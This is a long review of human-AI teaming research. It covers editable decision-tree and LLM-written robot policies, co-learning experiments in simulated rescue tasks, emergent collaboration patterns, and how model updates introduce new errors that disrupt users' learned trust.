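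Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, train such trees by reinforcement learning. The program plays many games and gradually adjusts the numbers in its policy towards actions that earn more points. A yes-or-no question has nothing to adjust gradually, so during training each question has a degree of "yes" between 0 and 1:

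yes = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here *x* is a list of facts about the kitchen (1 if true, 0 if false), *w* is the weight of each fact, *b* is a threshold and α sets how sharply the answer switches between 0 and 1. With a single fact of weight 1 and a threshold of 0.5, a true fact gives 0.73 when α is 2 and 0.99 when α is 10. To keep the tree readable, the program uses only one fact per question and rounds the answer to yes or no when it acts. When it learns, it calculates the adjustments as if it had not rounded.

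Each leaf holds probabilities, such as a 90% chance of fetching an onion and a 10% chance of fetching a dish. The researchers start with 256 leaves because larger trees learn better. They then remove branches the robot can never reach, such as one that requires an empty pot after an earlier question has found it full. This pruning doesn't change the robot's behaviour. In the two kitchens they used, it left trees of two and three leaves.

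Much of the tree's readability comes from decisions the researchers made before training. They had the tree use 13 yes-or-no facts to choose whole actions, such as "get an onion", and left the individual movements to a separate planner. A tree that chose every movement from the pixels on the screen would be much harder to read.

A neural network's choices depend on many numerical weights, so any explanation has to come from outside the network. One method is to train a decision tree to copy it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) recorded what trained networks did in many situations and fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to the records. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, the tree scored 488 points and the network 500. On a simulated running robot, the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898.

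A tree copy that scores so much lower than the network must be choosing different actions, so it would explain the network poorly. If the robot runs on the tree instead, the tree explains its actions exactly, but the robot performs worse. Editing the tree has no effect on a robot that still runs on the network.

### Reading the rules while building a house

An earlier study, *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021), tested what people gain from reading a partner's rules when they cannot change them. In the video game Minecraft, a person and an unfamiliar robot had to build a house from 89 pieces. The robot could gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as two decision trees with four leaves each. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and the other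 used that inference to choose the robot's next action.

The experiment compared a display with no explanation, one with a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one that showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered SAGAT questions every two minutes. The explanations did not improve perception, probably because people could already see the game from both players' viewpoints. Both the phrase and the tree improved comprehension, but the tree improved it more. Only the tree significantly improved projection, which included predicting the robot's next action.

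In the second experiment, 30 people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house with each display in turn. The researchers used their speed building the house alone to divide them into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with no explanation, but they did not finish sooner with the full tree. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and longer when they saw both of the robot's trees than when they saw only the one that determined its actions. But participants overall rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when they could see its tree.

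The display that taught people most when they were watching did not help them when they had to build a house. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts lost more time reading than they gained from understanding the robot. The researchers had already tuned the robot in a pilot study to cooperate well, so understanding it better could improve little. The difference between experts and novices is less certain than the overall result, because the groups were small and the researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the build times.

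People may benefit more from reading about the robot before the mission. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people worked with an AI agent on a fast-paced simulated surveillance task. Beforehand, some read documentation about the agent, some practised with it and some did neither. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. The most valuable information was how the agent made decisions and what it did better or worse than a person. People who had only practised worked out much of this themselves but reported a weaker understanding of the agent's internal processes.

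### Partners that work around the person

Paleja and colleagues then used Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game that many researchers use to test machine teammates. Two cooks fetch ingredients, fill pots, collect the soup in dishes and deliver it before time runs out. They share the points, so a high score seems to show good teamwork.

The researchers first looked at agents from earlier work, including one that another group had trained with imitations of human players. They played with this agent in a ring-shaped kitchen. When the person tried passing onions across the central counter, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored 0. The person had to adapt to the agent's one way of working, in which each cook carried their own onions round the ring, and the team then scored 40.

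They also designed a kitchen called Optional Collaboration, where a soup with both onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient earns 30. Two hand-written programs that worked separately scored 306 there, while two that passed each other ingredients scored 408. A neural network trained by *fictitious co-play*, or playing with a population of simulated partners of varying skill, scored about 295 with a simulated partner. About a third of the partners in its training population acted at random, and Paleja and colleagues suspect that the network therefore learned to get by without help.

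*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured how often four kinds of trained agent used a person's help. An offer of help was any action by the person that the agent could build on, such as putting an onion on a shared counter. When cooperation was optional, the agents failed to use 70% to 98% of these offers, and fictitious co-play used the smallest share. When neither the person nor the agent could make soup alone, the agents failed to use 37% to 41%. Useful exchanges correlated strongly with the score when cooperation was necessary (r = 0.81) but weakly when it was optional (r = 0.19).

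Some of these "offers" were probably not invitations, since people sometimes put an onion down just to free their hands, but the contrast between the kitchens is still large. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for useful exchanges in preliminary training runs, the agents cooperated more without losing points. This suggests that the usual training gives them too little reason to cooperate.

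### Fifty people and five kinds of partner

Paleja and colleagues tested whether people could fix such a partner themselves. They split 50 people into five groups of ten and gave each group a different kind of partner. Everyone played four rounds in Optional Collaboration and four in Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass items across a barrier. The table shows the results for Optional Collaboration.

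| Group | Partner's policy | Between rounds | Best score reached | Change over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person reads and edits the tree | Higher than the reading group | Improved |
| Retraining | Tree | The program retrains for five minutes, then the person reads the new tree | Lower than the network group | Improved |
| Reading | Tree | The person reads the tree | Lower than the editing and network groups | No significant change |
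| Hidden tree | Tree | The person waits | Lower than the network group | No significant change |
| Network | Neural network trained by fictitious co-play | The person waits | Highest, but not significantly above the editing group | No significant change |

In Forced Coordination, the network group did better than all four tree groups, and no group improved significantly. However, several people in the editing group beat the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds.

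The reading and hidden-tree groups had the same partner, so comparing them isolates the effect of reading the policy. Reading made no measurable difference to the score. People who could also edit the tree did better than people who could only read it, which suggests that reading helps when people can act on what they find.

The editing group also spent more time thinking about the game between rounds, which may account for some of its advantage. The retraining group improved without human editing, so improvement over the rounds doesn't depend on a person changing the rules. With only ten people per group, the study could have missed moderate differences.

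Editing suited some people much better than others. In Optional Collaboration, people familiar with decision trees improved more. The average usability rating for the editing screen was 58, but some people rated it below 35 and others above 75. Most participants were engineering students, and people without that background might find editing harder.

No group in Optional Collaboration came near the 408 points of the hand-written cooperative strategy. Without that benchmark, a comparison of the five groups would make the network look like a good teammate. Passing ingredients was worth about 100 points, but the learning methods had not found this strategy. People could not find it by reading the tree either, because it wasn't there. An editor had to think of it, write it into the robot's rules and play along.

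The score of 408 points came from two programs that both followed the plan without delay, so it would be hard for a team that includes a person to match. A fairer benchmark would be the score of a person who has learned the plan and plays it with the scripted robot.

### What readability costs

The trees started out weaker than the networks. With simulated partners, the tree scored 315 in Forced Coordination and the network 403. In Optional Collaboration, the tree scored 171 and the network 295. The trees had only two or three leaves, although 256 were available during training. Pruning removed only leaves that the robot could never reach, so the trees were small because training had not produced a better use for the other leaves. The network also trained with 96 partners, while the tree trained with one. The gap in scores therefore reflects the training methods as well as the performance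 lost by making the model readable.

Ringer and Tokic measured this loss in performance more directly by shrinking trees step by step. Their method removes the branches a robot uses least, runs the task again and restores branches if the score falls too far, since some rarely used branches are crucial. On a simulated moon landing, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 90% as much as the original network. With 126 leaves it scored 62%, but with 32 leaves, 78%. Scores varied widely between landings, so some of this unevenness may be chance. In most of their tasks, trees could shrink a good deal before the score dropped sharply.

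Ringer and Tokic measured readability by the number of leaves and did not test the trees on people. They accept that a larger tree with familiar terms may be easier to read than a smaller one. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also avoids human readers, using a policy's running time and memory consumption instead. Such measures take little effort, but they don't account for the reader's situation. In Minecraft, even trees with four leaves were too much for novices to use while building.

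A common argument is that a weaker machine teammate may overtake a stronger one if people can correct it. In a hypothetical example, a team with a neural network scores 300 points every round, while a team with an editable decision tree starts at 170 and improves by 40 points a round. The tree team first outscores the network team in round five, and its total score moves ahead in round eight. A four-round experiment would end before the tree team took the lead in either measure. In practice, the gains would also level off at some point.

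The reply assumes the network stays the same, as it did in Paleja and colleagues' study. *NestRL* (2026) describes a partner trained for mutual adaptation, which 25 people tried in a two-chef game. Teams with this partner delivered more often over successive episodes, while teams with a comparison agent stayed about level. An editable policy therefore has to compete with partners that people can learn to work with without reading any rules.

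### Rules written by language models

Another way to produce a readable policy is to have a language model write it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, had GPT-4o write two sets of rules for Overcooked, one to predict the partner's next action and one to choose the robot's. The robot then used the rules in a game with a simulated partner. The language model read a record of the game, picked out a branch of the rules that seemed to cause trouble and rewrote it. The program kept the new version if it scored at least as well as the best one so far. After ten rounds, the policy ran as ordinary code without the language model.

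In one kitchen, the robot's first rule was to fetch a dish whenever a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. The revised rule was to fetch the dish only when the pots were full. This and other revisions raised the average score from 160 to 187.

With unfamiliar simulated partners, the rules outscored every comparison method in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and role. In one role in a kitchen with narrow passages, they averaged 118 points, compared with 43 for fictitious co-play. This is the best evidence so far that a readable teammate can perform as well as a neural network. Some of the advantage may come from the hand-written program that turned instructions such as "pick up an onion" into individual steps, since the neural networks used their own interfaces.

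The rules are also harder to read than a tree with three leaves. The English version of the first policy has about 20 rules, and some overlap. If the robot's hands are empty, a soup is ready and a pot has room, the robot should get a dish under one rule and an onion under another. A reader has to know which rule takes priority.

Zhang and colleagues also had 20 volunteers play with the robot. The version that used its predictions of the partner had the highest average score in all five kitchens. But the volunteers only played, and GPT-4o did all the editing. The result is therefore evidence about how well a readable policy can perform, but it doesn't show that people gain from reading or correcting one.

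In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) let 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, shape the policy of a simulated racing car. Half gave only demonstrations, which trained a neural network. The other half also gave instructions such as "Desired speed is 70." A language model turned these instructions into a small program with named quantities, and the demonstrations set its numbers. This group could read an English summary of the car's strategy and revise their instructions.

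Both groups' cars drove about equally fast under normal conditions on the track where they had learned. On new tracks, from awkward starting positions and with random disturbances, the cars with instructions were faster. The cars did worse when the researchers replaced people's instructions with a structure the language model had written alone. One person took the term "border" from the summary and used it to tell the car when to accelerate.

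The car had no teammate, so the experiment doesn't show whether such editing improves cooperation. The summary also didn't clearly help people predict how the car would drive on new tracks. People who gave instructions did not expect significantly better driving there than people who gave only demonstrations, although the instructed cars did drive better.

A conversation after the mission could make a longer set of rules easier to use. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that replays a Minecraft mission from both players' viewpoints and lets the person ask GPT-4 about the robot's behaviour. The paper cites earlier studies in which language models explained robots' logs clearly but not always accurately. If the robot follows a decision tree, the tool also records which branch was active at each moment,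 so the person can check GPT-4's answer against the rule the robot used.

People can also make a policy worse by changing it. *Actionable AI* (2025), a study in which non-experts influenced a program that balances a pole on a cart, cautions that overriding the program too much can lower its performance. Paleja and colleagues suggest simulating an edited policy before the next round, much as Zhang and colleagues' program tests each revision. But the result depends on the simulated partner. If a person tells the robot to leave onions on the counter and the simulated partner never picks them up, the score will fall and the program will reject the edit. The same edit might work well with the person who wrote it, who knows to collect the onions.

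## Experiments on people and robots learning from each other

A person can correct a robot's rule only after someone discovers that it is wrong. In co-learning research, people and robots make such discoveries by working together. Each may know something the other doesn't, and at the start neither can tell what its partner is missing.

### What partners need in order to learn from each other

According to *Six Challenges for Human-AI Co-learning* by van den Bosch and colleagues, the members of such a team need a shared vocabulary (challenge 1) and shared agreements about who does what, including how to change those agreements (2). Each member also needs a working model of the task (3), of itself (4) and of its partners (5), and has to be able to explain its experiences to them (6).

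The challenges depend on one another. A robot that has recorded slow crossings on certain tiles has learned something about the task. But if the robot and the person don't share a concept of mud, the robot cannot pass this on, and the person cannot explain why the crossings are slow.

Van den Bosch and colleagues propose software assistants that translate knowledge a machine stores as numerical weights into terms people use, such as beliefs and goals. In an imagined disaster mission, one assistant detects that a drone operator has become absorbed in her data and reminds her of the drone's battery and an approaching storm. After the mission, the assistant explains its assessment, the team leader refines the explanation, and the operator chooses training scenarios to practise.

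Van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) set out three conditions that a task for studying this kind of learning must meet. Team members must depend on each other. They need repeated chances to adapt, since people in earlier studies seldom changed their behaviour at the first opportunity. They also need opportunities to reflect, because a quick adjustment can get round an obstacle without anyone learning its cause. For example, a person may adapt to a robot's lateness by searching its building in its place, without yet asking why it was late.

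*Emergent learning* happens during the work, as partners notice what goes well and repeat it. For *intentional learning*, designers create situations that help partners learn. Van den Bosch and colleagues do this with exercises they call learning design patterns, in which one partner might explain its behaviour, assign the other an action or prompt the other to reflect.

### A robot with a hidden operator

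Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested two exercises in 2022. In their version of the rescue task, the robot inspected buildings and cleared debris while the person treated the wounded. Participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a researcher in a side room controlled it, following a fixed protocol. This let the team study the exercises without building a robot that can explain itself and take in new rules.

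Halfway through the first mission, another earthquake struck. Participants knew from their instructions that nearby buildings then needed a new inspection. The robot's protocol did not include this rule, so the robot continued with its old list. After the first mission, 16 people did both exercises, while 15 went straight to the second mission.

In one exercise, the person asked for a report on the robot's puzzling action and saw the goal and beliefs behind it. In the other, the person completed a rule that began with an earthquake hitting the area, and the screen showed how the rule would change the robot's next steps. Thirteen of the 16 participants wrote a correct rule.

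When the researchers first asked how to improve the robot, 11 of the 16 participants suggested changing its behaviour, such as having it go to the affected buildings first, and only five suggested changing its knowledge. The difference matters when circumstances change. A robot ordered to revisit buildings after an earthquake would need another order after a flood, but one given the rule that new damage makes old inspections out of date might not.

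After the second mission, all 16 people who had done the exercises could explain what the robot had done following the earthquake, compared with 6 of the 15 who had not. They also felt more certain about which building it had gone to, although they did not remember the building significantly more often (15 of 16 against 12 of 15). The exercises did not improve the teams' results. In the second mission, the average score for the number and health of the victims saved was 7.95 with exercises and 8.05 without, and ratings of how smoothly the team worked were about the same.

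Participants' understanding did improve, but the exercises had given them much of the information the researchers later asked about. People who had just read the robot's goals and beliefs used the same terms in their answers. The other group received no equivalent information, so the experiment cannot show that an exercise works better than a short briefing with the same content.

The robot also behaved correctly in the second mission whatever rule each person had written. Nine of the 16 people with exercises remarked that it had improved, compared with two of the 15 without them, so the exercises seem to have drawn attention to a real change. But the three people who wrote a wrong rule saw the same improvement and could easily have concluded that their rule had worked.

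### Forty-five rescuers and four gaps in knowledge

For the 2025 experiment, van den Bosch and colleagues replaced the hidden operator with a program and made sure that the robot and the people each lacked some knowledge. The robot ignored mud and did not know that severely wounded victims need two carriers. The people missed the robot's earthquake warning and did not know that removing a jammed door takes two. After a tutorial, 45 people each completed two training missions and a test mission.

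Everyone could learn from the robot's behaviour, such as moving back and forth in front of a jammed door or going to a doorway shortly before an earthquake. Twenty-two people had only these cues, while the other 23 also received messages if they did not react. After about five seconds in the doorway, the robot explained that it was taking shelter. Five seconds later it asked the person to walk to the nearest doorway, and after five more, headquarters asked why the robot was standing still. This group could also teach the robot by message, for instance by telling it that mud slows it down.

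| What people noticed or knew | With exercises | Without exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mud slowed the robot | 15 of 23 | 7 of 22 |
| The robot would at first go through mud | 13 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| The robot did not know at first that severely wounded victims need two carriers | 14 of 23 | 14 of 22 |
| How to tell that an earthquake was coming | 18 of 23 | 8 of 22 |
| Where the robot would shelter | 23 of 23 | 12 of 22 |
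| Where to shelter themselves | 20 of 23 | 9 of 22 |

The exercises clearly helped people understand earthquakes and notice that the robot slowed down in mud. Participants also drew their predictions of the robot's first route on a map, but the difference between the groups' predictions could be due to chance. The exercises did not help people notice that the robot lacked knowledge about carrying. Nearly everyone learned to help with jammed doors, so that challenge could not show whether the exercises made a difference.

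Participants also drew the route they expected at the end of the collaboration, and 14 of 44 still drew it through mud. Some of them may have been right, because the robot avoided mud only after someone had taught it to, by instruction or example. The correct answer therefore depended on what had happened in each participant's missions.

People who were given no explanations made up their own. Many of those who had only the cues thought the robot in the doorway was doing nothing. Eleven said the shaking screen was their warning, although the earthquake had already begun by then. One participant saw the robot cross mud and concluded that only robots were allowed to do so. That theory fitted everything the participant had seen, so watching the robot for longer would not have corrected it.

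Feedback from the task was not always enough either. A red cross appeared on a rescuer who failed to shelter in time. Almost everyone noticed the cross, but only 3 of the 22 people who had no exercises could say when it appeared, compared with 11 of the 20 who had them.

The exercises made the work more demanding. People who had them rated their mental load at 9.74 on a scale from 0 to 20, against 6.64 for the others. They paid more attention to the robot's messages but did not watch its behaviour more closely. They also did not rate the collaboration as more fluent or feel more like a team.

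One measure of performance did improve. Earthquakes hit the people with exercises 8.5 times on average, compared with about 11 times for the others. No other performance measure differed significantly. The number of victims saved could not differ, because every team completed the mission, which required saving all of them.

People may have avoided some of the hits by following the robot's message rather than by using anything they had learned. The messages also contained answers to some of the later questions, as the 2022 exercises had. Because the messages always came in the same order, the results cannot show whether explaining, assigning or prompting reflection helped most. Comparing them would require a separate group for each.

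### Why the teams were not faster

Van den Bosch and colleagues had expected better understanding to improve performance. It mostly did not, possibly because the task was too easy. Participants called it fairly simple and felt little time pressure. This explains why both groups saved the same number of victims, but both could still have improved in other ways. Participants with exercises averaged 18.2 steps through mud, compared with 24 for those without.

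That difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small and individual results varied widely. If the true difference were as large as the observed one, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in four. The result is therefore weak evidence that the exercises had no effect on how people moved through the village.

The sessions may also have been too short. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the higher mental load came from learning that had not yet brought any benefit, but reading extra messages would also raise the load. A longer study could distinguish between these explanations, because the load from learning should fall and results should improve as people get to know the robot. Hamouche et al. describe a project that aims to design and evaluate mutual learning in the control of electricity grids, railways and air traffic, where people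 could work with the same system for much longer than one session.

In 2022, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues attributed their result instead to many participants treating the robot as a tool. The robot worked well without them, they sent it few commands, and they knew they would never work with it again. The 2025 task was partly an attempt to change this attitude. It offered more occasions when help was useful but not essential, and the robot answered every message and started exchanges itself. Participants interacted more with the robot and seemed more committed to the team than in 2022, though the two studies also used different tasks. The exercises still did not make teams faster, which suggests that seeing the robot as a tool was not the main obstacle.

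The best explanation for both experiments is that what people learned had little effect on the result. In the 2022 experiment, the missing rule affected the inspection of only two buildings. In the 2025 experiment, people could teach the robot to help carry victims without realising that it needed teaching. If they stood still beside a severely wounded victim for a while, the robot came to help, and after one joint rescue it knew to help in future. Everyone with exercises and nearly everyone without them gave this cue, so knowing about the gap in the robot's knowledge made almost no difference.

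Sheltering was different, because people who did not recognise the warning were likely to shelter too late. It was also the behaviour that the exercises improved. But a hit only slowed the rescuer temporarily, and waiting in a doorway also took time, so fewer hits did not necessarily mean a faster rescue. The avoidable loss *L*, used to calculate whether an inspection is worthwhile, was small.

A better test would use a gap in the robot's knowledge that people cannot fill by accident and that badly hurts the team's performance. For example, the robot might not know which bridges can bear its weight, and a collapse would end the mission. The person would have to work out what the robot was missing and tell it in time. If teams with exercises still performed no better, the problem would more likely lie in turning understanding into action.

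### A robot that learns during the mission

The 2025 experiment tested only what people learned. The robot's learning followed a script, so it could not draw a wrong conclusion or discover anything its designers had not foreseen. An earlier experiment by van Zoelen and colleagues (2021) used a robot that learned by trial and error while working with each person.

The team had to free a victim from a pile of rocks. The person could foresee how the rocks would fall but could lift only small ones. The robot could lift large rocks or break them, but might drop one on the victim. Twenty-four people took part, and the researchers analysed the behaviour of 22. Participants played five rounds with one pile and three with a harder one.

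The robot had three ready-made strategies: pick up all kinds of rock, wait and deal with the large ones, or break rocks. It divided the task into phases and estimated how well each strategy would do in each phase. All the estimates started at 0, and all the rewards were negative because they counted lost time and harm to the victim. If the first strategy it tried earned −10, the two untried strategies still had estimates of 0, so the robot tried them next. After three rounds it had usually tried all three, and from then on it chose the one with the highest estimate.

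This is a sensible way for a robot to learn, but its partner had to put up with the trials. Ratings of the collaboration fell in the second round, when the robot switched to a strategy that was harder to follow, recovered in the fourth, and fell again when the harder pile appeared. The screen did not show that the robot was experimenting. People who knew this might have interpreted the strange rounds differently and waited before judging what the robot could do.

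Eight people did not adapt to the robot, six learned to alternate between acting and waiting, and seven guided it by waiting above the rocks they wanted it to pick up or break. With these seven, the robot learned to use the two more specialised strategies earlier, before the harder pile appeared. Van Zoelen and colleagues take this as a sign that the person's learning affected the robot's.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers sorted people into groups after watching them and did not test the differences statistically. The influence may also have run the other way, with people guiding the robot because it already happened to favour those strategies. It is also unclear whether the guided robots learned something better, since partners can adapt to each other and still settle on a poor way of working. With most people, the robot came to prefer picking up everything from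 the first pile, which suited that pile because breaking rocks there could easily hurt the victim.

### Habits that nobody planned

Van Zoelen and colleagues also studied recordings of the rounds and found 23 recurring patterns in how people and robots adjusted to each other. Five were stable ways of working, such as taking turns or preventing damage that the partner was about to cause. The other 18 were sudden adaptations, often after a surprise or a discovery. For example, a person might realise what the robot's pause meant, or move close to the robot to try to communicate with it.

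In her 2025 dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, Van Zoelen reports similar behaviour in teams with physical robots. Partners usually settled into a way of working, kept to it for a while and then switched abruptly when something in the task changed. She calls these ways of working *collaboration patterns*, which emerge without anyone planning them.

Sudden switches are easy to miss in a learning curve averaged across teams. If one team discovers a good pattern in its third round, another in its fifth and another in its seventh, their average rises smoothly, although each team improved suddenly. To find out what a team learned, a researcher has to find the moment of the switch and see what happened just before it.

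The teams often found good patterns and then lost them. A person might discover that waiting above a large rock brought the robot over, use this twice and then go back to working alone. Van Zoelen suggests this happened partly because the partners could not communicate about the patterns, so neither could tell the other which way of working had succeeded or propose returning to it.

### Naming a pattern and storing it

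To make such communication possible, van Zoelen and her colleagues developed an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations between them, for describing collaboration patterns. People can describe a pattern in this vocabulary by filling in an on-screen form. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork* used the same kind of description to pass experience from one team to the next. In *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns*, people watched recordings of people and AI agents working together, looked for patterns and entered them in the form.

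Van Zoelen then tested letting people do this during their own collaboration. They used a "collaboration book" to record patterns they wanted to keep, and the machine could carry out its part of a pattern whenever the situation came up again. Teams with the book improved more over time than teams without it, and their members rated the collaboration much more highly. The advantage did not last when the task became more complex.

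These results are more favourable than those of the 2025 rescue experiment, perhaps because writing down a pattern changed what the machine did. The machine could act on an entry in the book, much as it can on an edit to a decision tree, whereas a person who understood the sheltering robot still had to act on that understanding. The book also lets people inspect a habit that would otherwise exist only in the timing of the two partners' actions.

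But people used the book to direct the machine. In teams with the book, the person took control and mutual adaptation broke down, whereas the person and machine in teams without it kept adapting to each other. With the person in control, the machine had less opportunity to contribute what it had learned by trial and error. Van Zoelen concludes that people like to control machines as tools, and that real partnership would require them to accept that the machine is better at some things.

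In the rock task, a team might do well to let the person take control, because the person could foresee which rocks would fall and the robot could not. But the person taking control makes the improvement harder to explain, because the book gave people both a shared description of their teamwork and a way to give orders. A comparison group that could give the machine orders but not store patterns would show how much the stored descriptions added.

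The person also had to recognise every pattern before the team could keep it. Van Zoelen leaves recognition by the machine to future work. A robot might detect, for instance, that rescues went faster when the person cleared the small rocks first. It could propose this as a pattern, and the person could check it against what they knew about falling rocks.

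## What happens to a team when its people and models keep changing

In van Zoelen's experiments, one person and one machine formed collaboration patterns within a few rounds. Over months, the person may leave and a supplier may replace the machine's model several times. Much of the evidence on this slower co-evolution concerns only one kind of change, in which a more accurate model replaces the old one.

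### How a more accurate model can make a team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that developers should judge an update by its effect on the team as well as by its accuracy. They imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The program is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where she still trusts it.

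Replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the team less accurate. Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which 20 it gets wrong. The user checks and corrects only those, so the team gets all 100 right. The new model is right on 86 cases but fails on 10 that the old model got right. If the user keeps checking the same 20 cases, they miss the 10 new errors and the team gets only 90 right.

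Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*:

compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right

Here the score is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. At 100%, the new model would make no new errors, and the user could safely keep their old habits.

How much the new errors matter depends on the stakes. In an experiment described below, Bansal and colleagues paid people 4 cents for accepting a right answer, took away 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and paid nothing when people worked out the answer themselves. Those payments give the following results for 100 cases:

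| | Answers accepted | Unseen errors | Cases checked | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 0 | 20 | $3.20 |
| New model, old habits | 80 | 10 | 20 | $1.20 |
| New model, after relearning | 86 | 0 | 14 | $3.44 |

Every 100 cases the user handles with old habits cost the team $2.00 compared with keeping the old model. Once the user has relearned, the team gains only 24 cents per 100 cases, so it needs more than 800 cases to make up the loss from each 100. If the supplier updates the model again before then, the team may never catch up, even though every version is more accurate than the last.

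The compatibility score covers all cases, but a user is at risk only on the cases they accept without checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update *locally compatible* when it introduces no new errors on cases where that user trusts the model. In the hospital example, a doctor who always checks predictions for elderly patients would not be at risk from the update.

### Testing updates on people, and training models to avoid new errors

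Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with online workers, who had to decide whether box-like objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. The only thing workers could learn was when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got a more accurate version of Marvin, which was right 85% of the time. In one group, the new version failed only on some of the objects the old one had got wrong, such as small blue squares. These workers did better than those who kept the old version. In another group, the new version failed on different objects, and these workers did worse than those who kept the old version. Their results settled again once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

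The experiment isolates the effect well, but the game made errors unusually easy to describe. The longer conference paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), found that people learn a model's errors more easily when the errors depend on few features and follow a consistent rule. Errors scattered across unrelated cases would be harder to relearn, and the compatibility score does not distinguish them from errors that follow a rule.

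Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors when a model is updated. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, using 200 examples for the first model in each pair and 5,000 for the second. The second model was always more accurate overall, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had got right. Some of the new errors probably occurred because the first models were weak and must have got some cases right by luck.

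To improve compatibility, the researchers added a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss, counted only where the old model was right)

The ordinary loss grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. If λ is 2, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts three times as much as the same mistake elsewhere. Developers could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes the same trade-off, in which a heavier penalty keeps the new model closer to the old one's predictions.

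### New errors in language models

An updated language model can also fail questions that its previous version answered correctly. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) report that this happened in all six updates to openly available models that they studied, even though average accuracy rose each time, by between 4 and 29 percentage points. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, one Qwen model correctly answered the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey.

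Researchers call such a change a *negative flip*. Sheng and Lu divide the number of flips by the number of cases the old model got right, so their rate is one minus the compatibility score. Others divide by all cases. The worked example has a flip rate of 12.5% by the first method and 10% by the second, so readers need to know the denominator before comparing papers.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) reduced negative flips by up to 40% with an extra training step. They gave the new model a small add-on and trained the add-on on text one token (roughly, a piece of a word) at a time. When it predicted the right token, they trained it to match the new model, and when it was wrong, they trained it to match the old one. The largest reduction came in a test of language understanding after an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

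Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a change from one wrong answer to another can matter, because a person may have learned to recognise and repair the familiar mistake. For example, someone who knows that a model always forgets to convert miles to kilometres can fix the result in seconds, but may miss a new kind of error in the same place.

Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips at the time of use, so that a person could check the risky answers or the system could send those questions back to the old model. The best warning sign for multiple-choice questions was the new model's low confidence, while for harder mathematics and code it was often a measure of how far the two models' probabilities had diverged.

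The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of programming tasks. Sending a question back can repair a flip, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, but it can also discard a correct answer that only the new model would have given. The researchers also chose the warning signs after seeing the results, so the method might do worse on a new update.

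All the models in that study were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and none used an explicit reasoning phase, so flip rates for the leading models could be quite different. The language-model studies also measured only the models' answers. Whether a flip harms a team depends on whether anyone was relying on the old answer, and finding that out requires an experiment with people.

### Updates that people don't notice

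People can relearn a model's weaknesses only if they realise the model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had 252 people use face recognition to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. In each of eight trials, the system used either a 2017 model or a much better one from 2021, chosen at random. After every trial but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed.

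Participants were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The older model returned 378 possible matches on average and the newer one 20. Participants saw these counts on the screen, but the difference didn't help them. They did rate the newer model as more accurate. An improvement can therefore affect someone's opinion of a system without their realizing that it is a different system.

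The newer model alone found 76% of the correct matches, compared with 54% for the older one. When people made the final choices, the share rose only from 56% to 63%, and their precision did not improve. So a team's results can improve much less than its model's. Participants had no long experience with either model, so these results don't show the harm from broken habits that Bansal and colleagues found.

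Suppliers don't always announce changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots' daily answers to the same questions. In late September 2026, Mistral moved its chatbot to a new interface, where the setting the researchers had been using appeared mainly under a new name. The chatbot's comments on presidential actions became almost three times as long, and the gap between its scores and the other models' average shrank by 40%.

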